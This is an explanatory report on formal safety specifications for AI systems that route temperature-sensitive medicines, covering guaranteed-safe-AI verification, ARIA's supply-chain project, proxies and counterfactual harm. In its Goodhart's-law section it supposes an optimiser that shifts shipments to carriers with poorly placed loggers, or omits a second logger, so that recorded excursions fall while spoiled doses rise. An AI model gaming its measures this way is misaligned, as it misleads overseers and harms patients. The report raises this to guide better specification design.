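# Writing formal safety specifications for AI decisions that affect patients

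## What a safety specification is

A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes or sequences of events are acceptable when an AI system makes decisions. It uses a mathematical or logical language with one fixed meaning, so that a computer can check the system against it. Engineers already write such specifications for robots, drones and the software inside medical devices. They are harder to write for decisions about medicines and patient care, because the outcomes people care about, such as whether a patient gets a working drug in time, are many steps removed from anything the AI system measures or controls. These decisions also have to account for regulation, cost and delivery dates as well as patient safety.

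*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. The likelihood and severity of a harm can be measured, but whether the risk is acceptable is a social judgement. Habli wants the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, to help make that judgement. A safety specification has to express both the risk and the judgement about its acceptability in symbols.

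An invented case makes the task concrete. A lorry is carrying 400 packs of a critical medicine to a hospital, and the packs must stay between 2 and 8°C. At noon, six hours from the hospital, the temperature logger in the load reads 6.7°C, and the reading is climbing by 0.3°C an hour. If nothing changes, it will pass 8°C at about twenty past four and stand at 8.5°C on arrival. People in the trade call a period outside the permitted range an excursion. An AI system receives the readings and has three options:

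- It can let the driver carry on.
- It can send the lorry to a cold store, where staff cool the load overnight, so that it arrives at nine the next morning.
- It can order replacement packs from a depot that has set them aside for a different hospital.

The hospital's own stock runs out at noon the next day.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that would handle such a decision with three separate components. It is a position paper that sets out a research agenda and reports no finished system.

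The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the state of the world and what the system then observes. For the shipment, it would cover how fast the load warms in the afternoon heat, how long each route takes, how the medicine degrades and how quickly the hospital uses its stock. The second is the safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes in the world model's terms. The third is a verifier, a procedure that establishes whether, or with what probability, the AI system meets the specification within the world model. Its result comes with a certificate that a regulator or a customer can check without repeating the search that produced it.

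Dalrymple and colleagues think testing, the usual alternative, is too weak for safety-critical uses. Testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

A world model lets the verifier check how a system's inputs relate to outcomes, which are what matter to a patient. Without one, the verifier can check only how inputs relate to outputs, for instance that the system orders a diversion whenever the logger reads above 7°C. The system can follow that rule every time and the medicine can still spoil, because the cold store is full or the logger sits next to the cooling vent. The world model needs only enough detail to cover what the specification mentions, so a model for this shipment can leave out the chemistry of the tyres.

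Every guarantee holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 21 hourly steps, from noon until nine the next morning, with an error probability of one in a thousand per step, a perfect proof supports about 97.9% confidence that the system will meet its specification in the real world.

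### The formal definition

An appendix to the same paper turns the three components into mathematics. The definition goes in five steps.

1. Fix three sets. S contains the world states, each a full description, at the chosen level of detail, of how things are at one moment, including facts nobody measures. O contains the observations, meaning what sensors, records or people report about the world state, perhaps wrongly. A contains the actions. The temperature inside each of the 400 packs belongs to the world state; the single number on the logger is an observation; "divert to the cold store" is an action.
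2. A policy π is the rule by which the AI system chooses. It takes the whole history of observations and actions so far, and returns a probability for each possible next action. In symbols, π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A), where the asterisk stands for a sequence of any length and Δ for probability distributions. In practice the policy is often a neural network.
3. A world model m takes a world state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what the next world state is: m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), where P means "sets of".
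4. A safety specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns one number between 0 and 1: ψ: Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models.
5. A verifier computes or estimates that number. It may return a range instead of an exact value. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer lies in some permissible set, which somebody has to choose.

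The third step is unusual because it returns a set of probability distributions. Most models of chance return only one, which the definition allows as a special case. The set represents what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can defend any particular probability. Suppose the lorry has either a leaking door seal or a failing compressor, and there is no sound basis for saying which is more likely. A policy that diverts early keeps every pack below 8°C with probability 0.9995 if the seal is leaking and 0.992 if the compressor is failing (both numbers are made up). Averaging them would require a probability for each fault. A cautious specification uses the lower figure, so this policy scores 0.992. It passes if the permissible set is everything from 0.99 upwards. If the permissible set starts at 0.995, the policy fails, though it would pass if the compressor fault were ruled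 out.

In the fourth step, the specification scores a whole policy within a whole model, rather than single states or decisions. It can therefore compare a policy with what would have happened under a different one. One example, from Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA), is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. To evaluate that, a verifier must run both policies through the same model and compare the results.

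People have to choose the 0.99, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally reached by collective deliberation, which is close to Habli's view of acceptability. Ammann adds a practical reason to take the choice seriously. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, humans will have less to take on trust, until only the specifications and the assumptions around them remain, so people will need to read those documents most carefully.

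### How it differs from a reward function

Much of the research on AI safety describes good behaviour with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. Training pushes the system to maximise the total. Dalrymple and colleagues treat specifications as a broader category that includes bounded reward functions as a special case.

Safety specifications differ from reward functions partly because they can express things that reward functions typically cannot. A specification can use a probabilistic version of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always", "never" and "within two hours". It can include counterfactual questions of the kind Ammann describes. It can also state properties that compare several possible courses of events, for instance that two hospitals with the same need would get the same treatment.

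The other difference is that a specification may not contain an unbounded evaluation of the world state. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise stops. "Every hospital on the route holds at least two days' stock" meets this condition, because there is nothing further to gain once it is true, but "Deliver as many doses as possible" does not. The stopping point matters because the quantities people write down are nearly always stand-ins for the ones they care about, and hard optimisation tends to make the two diverge. For example, a system that scored higher for every tenth of a degree the logger reading fell could raise its score by cooling the load until the medicine froze, or by blowing cold air at the logger.

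In the formal definition, the permissible set provides the stopping point. If the threshold is 0.99, a policy that scores 0.992 has done enough. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 does not by itself create a stopping point, because an open-ended quantity can be rescaled to fit that range. For example, if a plan that costs c pounds scores 1/(1 + c), every pound saved still raises the score.

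### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The shipment examples in the table were added for this report.

| Level | What serves as the specification | For the shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The system acts, and people find out afterwards |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Experienced planners rate its decisions |
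| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | "Keep the medicine safe", as a language model reads it |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | No pack goes above 8°C on the lorry |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts | A formula that relies on a trained network to decide which packs are "still fit for use" |
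| 5 | Many parts composed by AI, with humans auditing every part | AI drafts rules for each product and route, and specialists check them all |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety, at great effort | Every way in which a routing decision could hurt a patient |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The shipment is one case among all others |

A supply-chain specification starts at level 3, because a temperature range, a deadline and a ban on releasing uncleared stock are all limited properties with obvious formulas. The specification moves to level 4 when it depends on a learned model of how the product degrades, and to level 5 if AI drafts the rules and people audit them. A demand that the system meet patients' needs overall approaches level 6. Transporting the product doesn't require level 7, because the context determines most of what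 "safe" means, and this is a large part of the appeal of narrow applications.

A medical task is not necessarily narrow. One of the paper's examples is a diagnostic agent whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely from the symptoms and recommend effective treatment. Unlike the 2 to 8°C range, which is already nearly a formula, this specification is an aim stated in English. It does not define a function from policies and models to numbers, and it is far from clear how anyone would write one.

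### A specification for medicine supply chains

The fullest attempt to apply the framework in this setting is SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management). ARIA funds it through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that has since turned mainly to cybersecurity. The start-up HASH leads the project with computer scientists at Oxford, including David Parker, who co-created PRISM, a tool for verifying systems that involve chance. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) lists the sizing of safety stocks and the handling of temperature excursions among the processes the project set out to model.

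ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH's write-up of the project's first year, defines a safety specification as a formal description of acceptable and unacceptable outcomes "with reference to observable states of the world". The specification covers patient safety first, for example the on-time availability of critical medicines, and then regulatory compliance, quality thresholds, security constraints and environmental limits. It also includes the business outcomes of lower cost, less waste and faster delivery.

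This definition differs from the one by Dalrymple and colleagues in two ways. Lower cost and faster delivery can never be fully achieved, so they break the rule about bounded specifications unless someone turns them into limits, such as "no more than £2,000 above the planned cost". This definition also restricts specifications to observable states, whereas the original allows them to include things nobody observes, such as the potency of the medicine in pack 212, which the patient depends on.

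The shipment case follows one of the project's proposed uses, a system that forecasts excursions and acts before they happen, by rerouting a load or pausing it until the temperature settles. HASH lists four safety criteria for it:

- The system must never recommend actions that increase the risk of an excursion.
- It must never let a product through to delivery that has failed, or that still needs an assessment after an excursion.
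- It must always detect excursions correctly and respond to them.
- When it reallocates or redirects products, overall business and patient needs must still be met, so that it does not, for example, take stock from a higher-priority destination for a lower one.

These are English sentences, and only the second is close to a formula. The first does not specify the baseline for the increase in risk. Read literally, it could forbid sending any replacement packs, because a second lorry brings its own chance of an excursion. Sensors can fail, so no system can guarantee the "always" in the third, and a usable version would have to specify a probability. The fourth depends on a ranking of destinations that someone has to draw up and defend.

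The list is based on more than a hundred interviews, held during 2025, with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. The team also built a library of supply-chain processes, worked with Oxford to translate them into mathematical models, and generated synthetic data because companies guard their real data. The team found that much of the logic behind decisions, including when people may bend a rule, is in experts' heads and not in any system of record. Someone who writes a specification from the official procedures alone will therefore miss part of what the organisation does.

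HASH has a commercial interest here. It is a venture-backed company that sells a platform for integrating data and automating decisions, offers it free to pilot partners, and ends its write-up with an invitation to get in touch. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weaker evidence that this particular remedy would help. The ARIA report gives no interview protocol and few counts to support its findings. It does include views that go against HASH's interest in selling automation. Across many interviews, people did not consider full automation desirable in the near term and wanted to approve or change decisions before they took effect.

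### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

In *HASH* (2026), an ARIA interview with two of that company's leaders, chief technology officer Ciaran Morinan describes discovering, sometimes late, that two people who both said "specification" meant completely different things. Software engineers have known about this problem for decades, and the most useful remedy is a distinction that Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out in the 1990s.

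Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which is the computer and software to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will judge the machine's effects. Requirements concern the environment. A customer who orders a lift controller wants the lift to come when somebody presses the button, and can say so without mentioning a computer. Zave goes further, saying that for requirements the environment is all there is. The machine meets the environment only at certain shared points, such as a motor switch it can throw or a sensor it can read. This distinction between machine and environment leads to three kinds of statement.

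- A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment that people want the machine to bring about.
- An environment assertion, E, describes what holds in the environment whatever the machine does. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, uses the name domain assumption.
- A specification, S, is a condition on the shared points alone, which a programmer can implement with no further knowledge of the environment.

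The work is complete when R follows logically from E and S together, which Jackson writes as E, S ⊢ R. In his lift example, the sensor at each floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. These are facts about the environment (E). The specification (S) is to stop the motor when the sensor switches on. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brakes wear and the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops, the software still meets its specification, but passengers face a step of nearly four inches.

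Here is the shipment in the same form, one line for each:

- **Requirement:** no pack gets warmer than 8°C while it is on the lorry.
- **Domain assumptions:** the warmest pack is never more than 0.5°C above the logger reading, the reading rises by at most 0.3°C an hour, and the driver has the load in a cold store within an hour of an order to divert.
- **Specification:** within ten minutes of the logger reaching 7.0°C, send the driver an order to divert.

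In the 70 minutes between the trigger and the cold store, the reading can rise by 0.35°C, so the warmest pack reaches at most 7.0 + 0.35 + 0.5 = 7.85°C, which is within the limit. But if packs near the doors run a full degree above the logger, they can reach 8.35°C and exceed it, even though the AI system meets its specification. Jackson distinguishes failures of this kind, where the software satisfies its specification but the result may still be disastrous, from programming errors, for which he cites the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

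The two vocabularies use "specification" differently. For Dalrymple and colleagues, a safety specification is a condition on outcomes in the world, which Jackson calls a requirement. Their world model corresponds to his domain assumptions, but it uses probabilities where he uses plain assertions. His specification corresponds to a condition on the policy's inputs and outputs. A supply-chain manager who asks for "the specification" may therefore want either the 8°C rule or the ten-minute rule. Verifying the ten-minute rule confirms the 8°C rule only if someone has also checked the half-degree assumption.

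Some requirements cannot be met by any software specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise, but no software can meet it because a conventional lift cannot tell one passenger from another. He calls this a problem of environment engineering, because someone has to change the equipment first. A rule about the temperature of each pack may have the same problem when there is one logger for 400 packs, and the remedy would be more loggers.

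## Choosing which states of the world the specification may mention

Suppose the logger in the lorry sits against the wall of the box, next to the cooling vent. It reads 5°C, while a vial in the middle of the load is at 9°C. The load passes the 2 to 8°C rule if the rule refers to the reading, but fails if it refers to the vial. The hospital cares about temperature because it wants doses that still work, and it wants those for the sake of its patients' health. The writer of a specification has to decide whether it should refer to the reading, the vial's temperature, whether the dose still works, or the patient's health.

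Badly placed sensors are common. *Visual inspection of vaccine storage conditions in general practices* reports on inspections of 75 refrigerators. Of the probes and thermometers whose position was known, 40% were touching an outer wall, and one thermometer was in the door, under the egg container. *Using freeze-preventive cold boxes in rural Nepal* reports that researchers had to discard a large portion of one set of readings because the loggers were touching the ice packs, outside the vaccine compartment.

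A sensor in the right place can still measure something other than the vaccine's temperature. A probe hanging in the air reacts each time the refrigerator door opens, while a vial warms slowly. *Effectiveness of a web-based education program to improve vaccine storage conditions*, the protocol for a trial called Keep Cool, therefore specifies a probe immersed in glycol, which follows the temperature of the vials more closely. *Vaccine cold chain in general practices*, which also carries the Keep Cool name, reports measurements from an ordinary air probe, which the researchers chose for financial reasons. A thermometer reading also covers only one moment, so a health worker who finds it between 2 and 8°C may wrongly conclude that the vaccines are safe, as *Tools and approaches to ensure quality of vaccines throughout the cold chain* points out.

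### Three ways to write the condition

The writer can put the condition on the readings, on the true state, or on a probability given the readings. For the shipment, the three versions might be as follows (the 95% potency limit is made up):

- Every logger reading between loading and delivery lies between 2 and 8°C.
- Every dose has at least 95% of its labelled potency when it reaches the hospital.
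- Given all the readings so far, the probability that a dose is below 95% potency is at most 1%.

Anyone who has the log can check the condition on readings. The check needs no world model, takes a few lines of code that can run while the lorry is moving, and can be repeated by an inspector years later. Nobody can seriously dispute whether a load passed, but a pharmacist or a patient can question whether a pass shows that the vials stayed at a safe temperature, since the load with the 9°C vial passes. A good load can also fail, because two minutes with the door open may push an air probe to 10°C while the vials barely warm.

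ARIA's supply-chain report defines excursions this way, as readings outside the range. One of its safety criteria is that the system must always detect excursions correctly. Under this definition, the criterion is very easy to meet, because the system only has to compare each reading with 2 and 8. If "excursion" means a warm vial, no system with one logger for 400 packs can meet the criterion.

The obvious fix is to add a margin. If vials can be up to 4°C warmer than the logger, requiring readings of at most 4°C keeps every vial at or below 8°C. Dalrymple and colleagues call conditions like this conservative, meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. A margin doesn't always work, though. If some vials can also be 4°C colder than the logger, the reading must be at least 6°C to keep those vials at or above 2°C, and at most 4°C to keep the warmer ones at or below 8°C. No reading meets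 both conditions, so someone has to move the logger or add more loggers.

A condition on the true state avoids these problems by specifying what people want. A verifier can check it before anyone uses the system, because the world model includes each dose's potency as a variable. Nobody can check it directly during transport. A laboratory can measure a vial's potency, but the test uses up the vial.

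The policy sees only observations, so if a sound load and a spoiled one can produce the same readings, it has to treat them alike. Demanding certainty that no spoiled dose gets through would then force it to reject both. According to *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), this is a general limit, because the specification and the risk are defined on the system's states, and translating them into conditions on observations usually loses precision. Arguments about the true-state condition become arguments about the model. The manufacturer can contest the curve that relates temperature to potency, and the carrier can contest the assumptions about how heat spreads through the load, but patients will rarely be able to contest either.

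Because the policy doesn't know the true state, the condition on probability limits how likely a bad state may be. A monitor is a program that estimates this probability while the system runs. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) represents the system as a hidden Markov model, in which hidden states change at random and each state produces visible readings. The risk of a series of readings is the probability, given those readings, that the current state is dangerous. The series counts as unsafe if its risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

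Here is the calculation for the shipment, with invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of loggers sit against a cold wall and the rest are well placed. A wall logger shows a steady 5°C on 60% of trips, and a well-placed one on 30%. After a steady 5°C, a dose has a 10% chance of being below the potency limit if the logger is on the wall, and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the steady reading raises the probability of a wall logger from 5% to

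0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 9.5%.

The risk for a dose is therefore 0.095 × 10% + 0.905 × 0.1%, or about 1.04%, so the load narrowly fails the 1% limit. If 4% of loggers were on the wall instead of 5%, the risk would be 0.86% and the load would pass. If lorries were like the refrigerators in the inspection study, with 40% of sensors on the wall, the risk would be 5.8%. A carrier whose load fails at 1.04% will want to dispute the 5% figure, so whoever defends the specification will need evidence for it.

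The 1% limit also needs a unit, such as a pack or a load. A limit of 1% for each pack allows an average of four bad packs in a load of 400. At that limit, the chance that the load contains at least one bad pack is 1% if the packs are either all good or all bad, and about 98% if they fail independently.

Monitoring is harder when nobody can defend any particular probability, as with the leaking seal and the failing compressor. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, found that the usual ways of tracking the possible states do not scale in such systems, because their memory use can grow exponentially. They offer a tractable alternative based on model checking, an automated search through everything a model allows to happen. A monitor can also be designed to overestimate the risk as a precaution. Even an ideal monitor will get some loads wrong,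 because its only input is the readings.

A writer can use all three kinds of condition together. The goal refers to potency, and the probability limit sets how sure the system must be of reaching that goal. The driver gets a simple rule about readings, derived from the other two conditions using the world model.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they care about but cannot measure directly. The logger reading is a proxy for the temperature of the vials, which is a proxy for potency, which is a proxy for the medicine's effect on a patient. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations and still reliably diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy. The usual name for this is Goodhart's law, which they quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

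In ordinary use, nobody chooses actions for their effect on the gap between the reading and the vial, so habit and accident determine its size. An optimiser searches many possible actions for those that score best, and actions that widen the gap in the right direction score well. It can choose such actions without intending to deceive anyone and without touching the logger.

Suppose a system assigns 1,000 shipments of medicine to carriers, and its specification limits the number of recorded temperature excursions. Carrier A puts its loggers in the middle of the load and records excursions on 5% of trips, which is also how often the medicine gets too warm. Carrier B puts its loggers on the cold wall and records excursions on 1% of trips, but the medicine gets too warm on 8%. If the system moves all the shipments from A to B, its report will accurately show recorded excursions falling from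 50 to 10, while the number of shipments that get too warm rises from 50 to 80.

A limit on estimated risk has a similar weakness. Suppose 0.8% of doses arrive below the potency limit. With a single uninformative logger, the monitor estimates a 0.8% risk for every load, so every load passes the 1% limit. A second logger would identify the 5% of loads where the risk is 12% and lower the estimate for the others to about 0.2%. A policy that leaves the second logger off therefore passes more loads than one that uses it, though the doses are no better. To prevent this, the specification has to state which readings the system must take.

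Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, quantified a Goodhart effect in medicine. They used a model, fitted to data from randomised trials, of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The usual target is the average reduction in symptoms, which their model maximises at 19.3 mg a day. They also calculated the expected harm, defined as how much better patients would have done without the drug, counting only those who would have done better. Near the 19.3 mg dose, small gains in average benefit came with large increases in harm. Giving up 0.2% of the average benefit halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% cut it by 90%.

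These figures come from a model, not from patients on the two doses. They also depend on the assumption that the same chance factor governs a patient's response at every dose. No trial can test this, because no patient can go through the same weeks both on and off the drug. The proxy is an average, so the result is not evidence about systems that exploit their sensors. It does illustrate how much can be lost in the last stretch of optimisation, where the proxy hardly improves.

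### Why harm is not a property of the final state

The aripiprazole calculation used a quantity that nobody could determine from the patients' final condition, however well they measured it. If two treated patients die with identical records, the treatment may have harmed only one of them, because that patient would have lived without it and the other would have died anyway.

Richens and colleagues compare two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so its survival rate is also 0.8.

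To find the harm, they describe each patient by three hidden, independent factors. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated; 40% are resistant to treatment 1; and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if they are resistant and not robust, so they would have died untreated too. A patient on treatment 2 dies if they are allergic. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have lived untreated, so the probability that treatment 2 kills someone who would otherwise have survived is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

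| Per 1,000 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | – | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | – | 0 | 100 |

Both treatments save a net 300 people, but treatment 1 saves 300 and causes no deaths, while treatment 2 saves 400 and causes 100 deaths. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in average outcome between an action and the baseline always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. A specification that mentions only survival therefore cannot distinguish the two treatments. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term harm rate for the share of people who do worse under an action that is better on average, and notes that this rate can be large when effects vary widely between people.

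Counting a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1 corrects the survival score only while treatment 2 is the one that causes fatal reactions. If the population changes so that treatment 1 starts to cause them and treatment 2 stops, the penalty falls on the wrong treatment. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this for any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. As long as patients care about outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the baseline, there is some change in how outcomes come about after which the best-scoring policy is needlessly harmful, even if its developers retrain it. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as well on average with less harm. The theorem does not give the probability of such a change.

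### A formal definition of harm

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a causal model, a utility and a default utility. The causal model is a set of variables, one of which stands for the outcome, with an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its causes. To work out what would have happened under a different action, you override the equation for the action and recompute the variables that depend on it. The utility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good each outcome is for the person concerned. The default utility is the level below which an outcome can count as harm.

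An event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. There is an alternative event such that what happened, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the outcome that the alternative would really have produced is no worse than the actual one.

Suppose the system lets the driver carry on, the load spoils, and a patient goes without the medicine for a day, which gives the patient a utility of 0.3. The default utility is 0.9, for a patient who gets a working dose on time. If the system had sent the lorry to the cold store, the packs would have arrived at nine the next morning, before the hospital ran out, and the patient's utility would have been 0.9. Letting the driver carry on therefore strictly harmed the patient.

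The word "caused" in the second condition covers cases that "would not have happened otherwise" misses. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so a plain comparison of the two outcomes shows no harm. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the event changes. One such fact is that the cannonball did not kill Batman. If that fact stays fixed and the heart attack is removed, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

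The default utility separates harming someone from failing to help them. An American waiter and a European waiter are both worse off without a tip than with one, but Beckers and colleagues count only the American as harmed, because he could expect a tip. In the shipment case, the depot has set packs aside for another hospital. Suppose the default for that hospital includes the packs and the default for the lorry's hospital doesn't. Taking the packs can then harm the other hospital's patients, but leaving them at the depot cannot harm patients at the lorry's hospital, however useful the packs would have been.

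Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, adopt a simplified version of this definition as a starting point for safety specifications. They admit that applying it in a complex world model, accounting for all the later consequences of an event, would be a serious challenge.

### Which default, and which alternatives?

The verdict depends heavily on the default. Suppose a patient with the imaginary disease gets no treatment and dies. If a doctor failed to give treatment 1 when the guidelines required it, the natural default is treatment 1. The patient was not robust but had a 60% chance of not being resistant, so the expected harm is 0.6. If instead a passer-by with no duty of care failed to give the same patient treatment 1, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero.

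Critics can fairly say that a definition this flexible lets people get whatever answer they want. Beckers and colleagues regard the flexibility as an advantage, because it shows where a disagreement lies. They describe a hospital whose scan-reading system is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. The definition doesn't settle the argument, but both sides can see from it that they disagree about the default. That is useful in a courtroom, but for a specification someone has to choose the default before the verifier can start.

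Richens and colleagues use a default action in place of a default utility. They give no general recipe for choosing it, and compare it to a trial's control group, which the person asking the question also has to choose. Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug, the doctor has harmed the patient, but when the guideline treatment is the default, comparing it with itself shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not necessarily the right thing to do. Someone who wants to know whether the drug did harm should compare it with no drug. So a specification may need one baseline for judging the drug and another for judging the doctor.

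The list of alternatives in the model matters just as much. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its designers allow a human driver ten seconds to react, so the car steers itself into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. If the model's only alternative is to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more, the harm is not strict. Bob says he could have avoided both the stationary car and the fence if the car had alerted him. If "alert Bob" is added to the model and he is right, the harm becomes strict. A company can therefore make its system look better by leaving an option out of its model, such as the depot in the shipment model.

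Including every alternative causes a different problem. Of the 200 patients in 1,000 who die on treatment 1, 80% are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived on it. Of the 200 who die on treatment 2, 80% would have survived on treatment 1. Compared with the best alternative for each patient, both treatments do harm at a rate of 0.16, and the difference that motivated the example disappears. Richens and colleagues raise this objection to Beckers and colleagues' approach and point out that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo.

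They also argue that the other definition finds harm where there is none. Suppose the system lets the driver carry on and the load spoils, but a power cut at the cold store would have ruined it if the lorry had been diverted there. The power cut did not actually spoil this load. If that fact is held fixed, the medicine survives when the lorry is diverted, so the definition counts carrying on as harmful even though diverting would have ended just as badly. The equations are the same as in the Batman case, where the verdict seemed right. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single formula fits every case, and let the user choose which causal paths to count. Beckers and colleagues think this gives the user too much freedom to tailor the result. In a safety specification, that freedom is tolerable only if someone chooses the paths in advance and writes the choice down.

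Other critics doubt that anyone should use counterfactual harm at all. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that researchers never observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so a trial can only put bounds on the harm. For either of the imaginary treatments, trial results of 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it are compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 0.2. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from knowing how the treatments work and assuming that the hidden factors are independent.

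Sawant and Stensrud's other objection is that comparing treatments by harm can lead in a circle. In an invented tuberculosis example, they rank six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6):

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant infection (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
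| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multi-drug-resistant infection (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A doctor who switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm could therefore go from nothing to strong antibiotics to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics fail the same test against nothing. Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its average utility is lower than that of standard care. Trials can measure average utility, and comparing treatments by it never produces a circle.

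The circle depends on counting how many patients do worse while ignoring by how much, and on changing the baseline with every comparison. If a specification scores every option against one fixed baseline, each option gets a single number, and the ranking cannot form a circle. But when the baseline is no treatment, withholding treatment causes zero harm, so a system that only minimised harm would not prefer treatment 1, which also causes none. Richens and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a multiple λ of the harm from the utility. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

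The interventionist definition also has a drawback, because it rates the two treatments as equal. Someone who thinks it matters that the drug kills 100 patients who would have lived, even though it saves 100 others, needs the counterfactual definition and has to defend a model that trials cannot fully confirm.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

The example specification in Ammann's thesis for ARIA limits how likely harm may be under the system's policy, compared with doing nothing. That description fits two different formulas. Write H for the harmful outcome, π for the system's policy and δ for the limit:

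- P(H under π) − P(H under doing nothing) ≤ δ
- P(H under π, and no H under doing nothing) ≤ δ

The difference formula is the interventionist one, and it allows lives saved to offset lives lost. The joint formula counts only the people whom the policy makes worse off. With H as death and δ as 0.05, treatment 2 passes the difference formula, which gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, but fails the joint formula, which gives 0.1.

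The joint formula also requires a more detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as returning probabilities for what follows each action. Those probabilities give the death rate with and without treatment, but they don't show whether the same patients die in both cases. The writer can fix this by including hidden factors in the world state, such as whether a patient is allergic or, for the shipment, whether the door seal leaks and whether the cold store will lose power tonight. The verifier can then start both runs from the same world state and compare them case by case. So the choice of formula partly determines which states the model has to contain.

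"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. For the shipment, it could mean that the driver carries on, or that the company has no AI system, in which case a human dispatcher would have noticed the rising temperature. Suppose a patient misses an effective dose with probability 30% if the driver carries on, 4% if a dispatcher decides and 6% if the system decides. If the system may raise this probability by at most one percentage point compared with doing nothing, it fails against the dispatcher but passes easily against the driver, as almost any policy would against such a bad baseline.

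Someone therefore has to fix the baseline before the results come in. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the risks of AI agents' actions. Its contract specifies the safe default in advance, so the operator cannot pick a more flattering one after seeing the price. The default is the available action that serves the same intent with the least outside commitment, which is not always inaction. For "send the replacement packs", it might be to reserve the packs without dispatching them.

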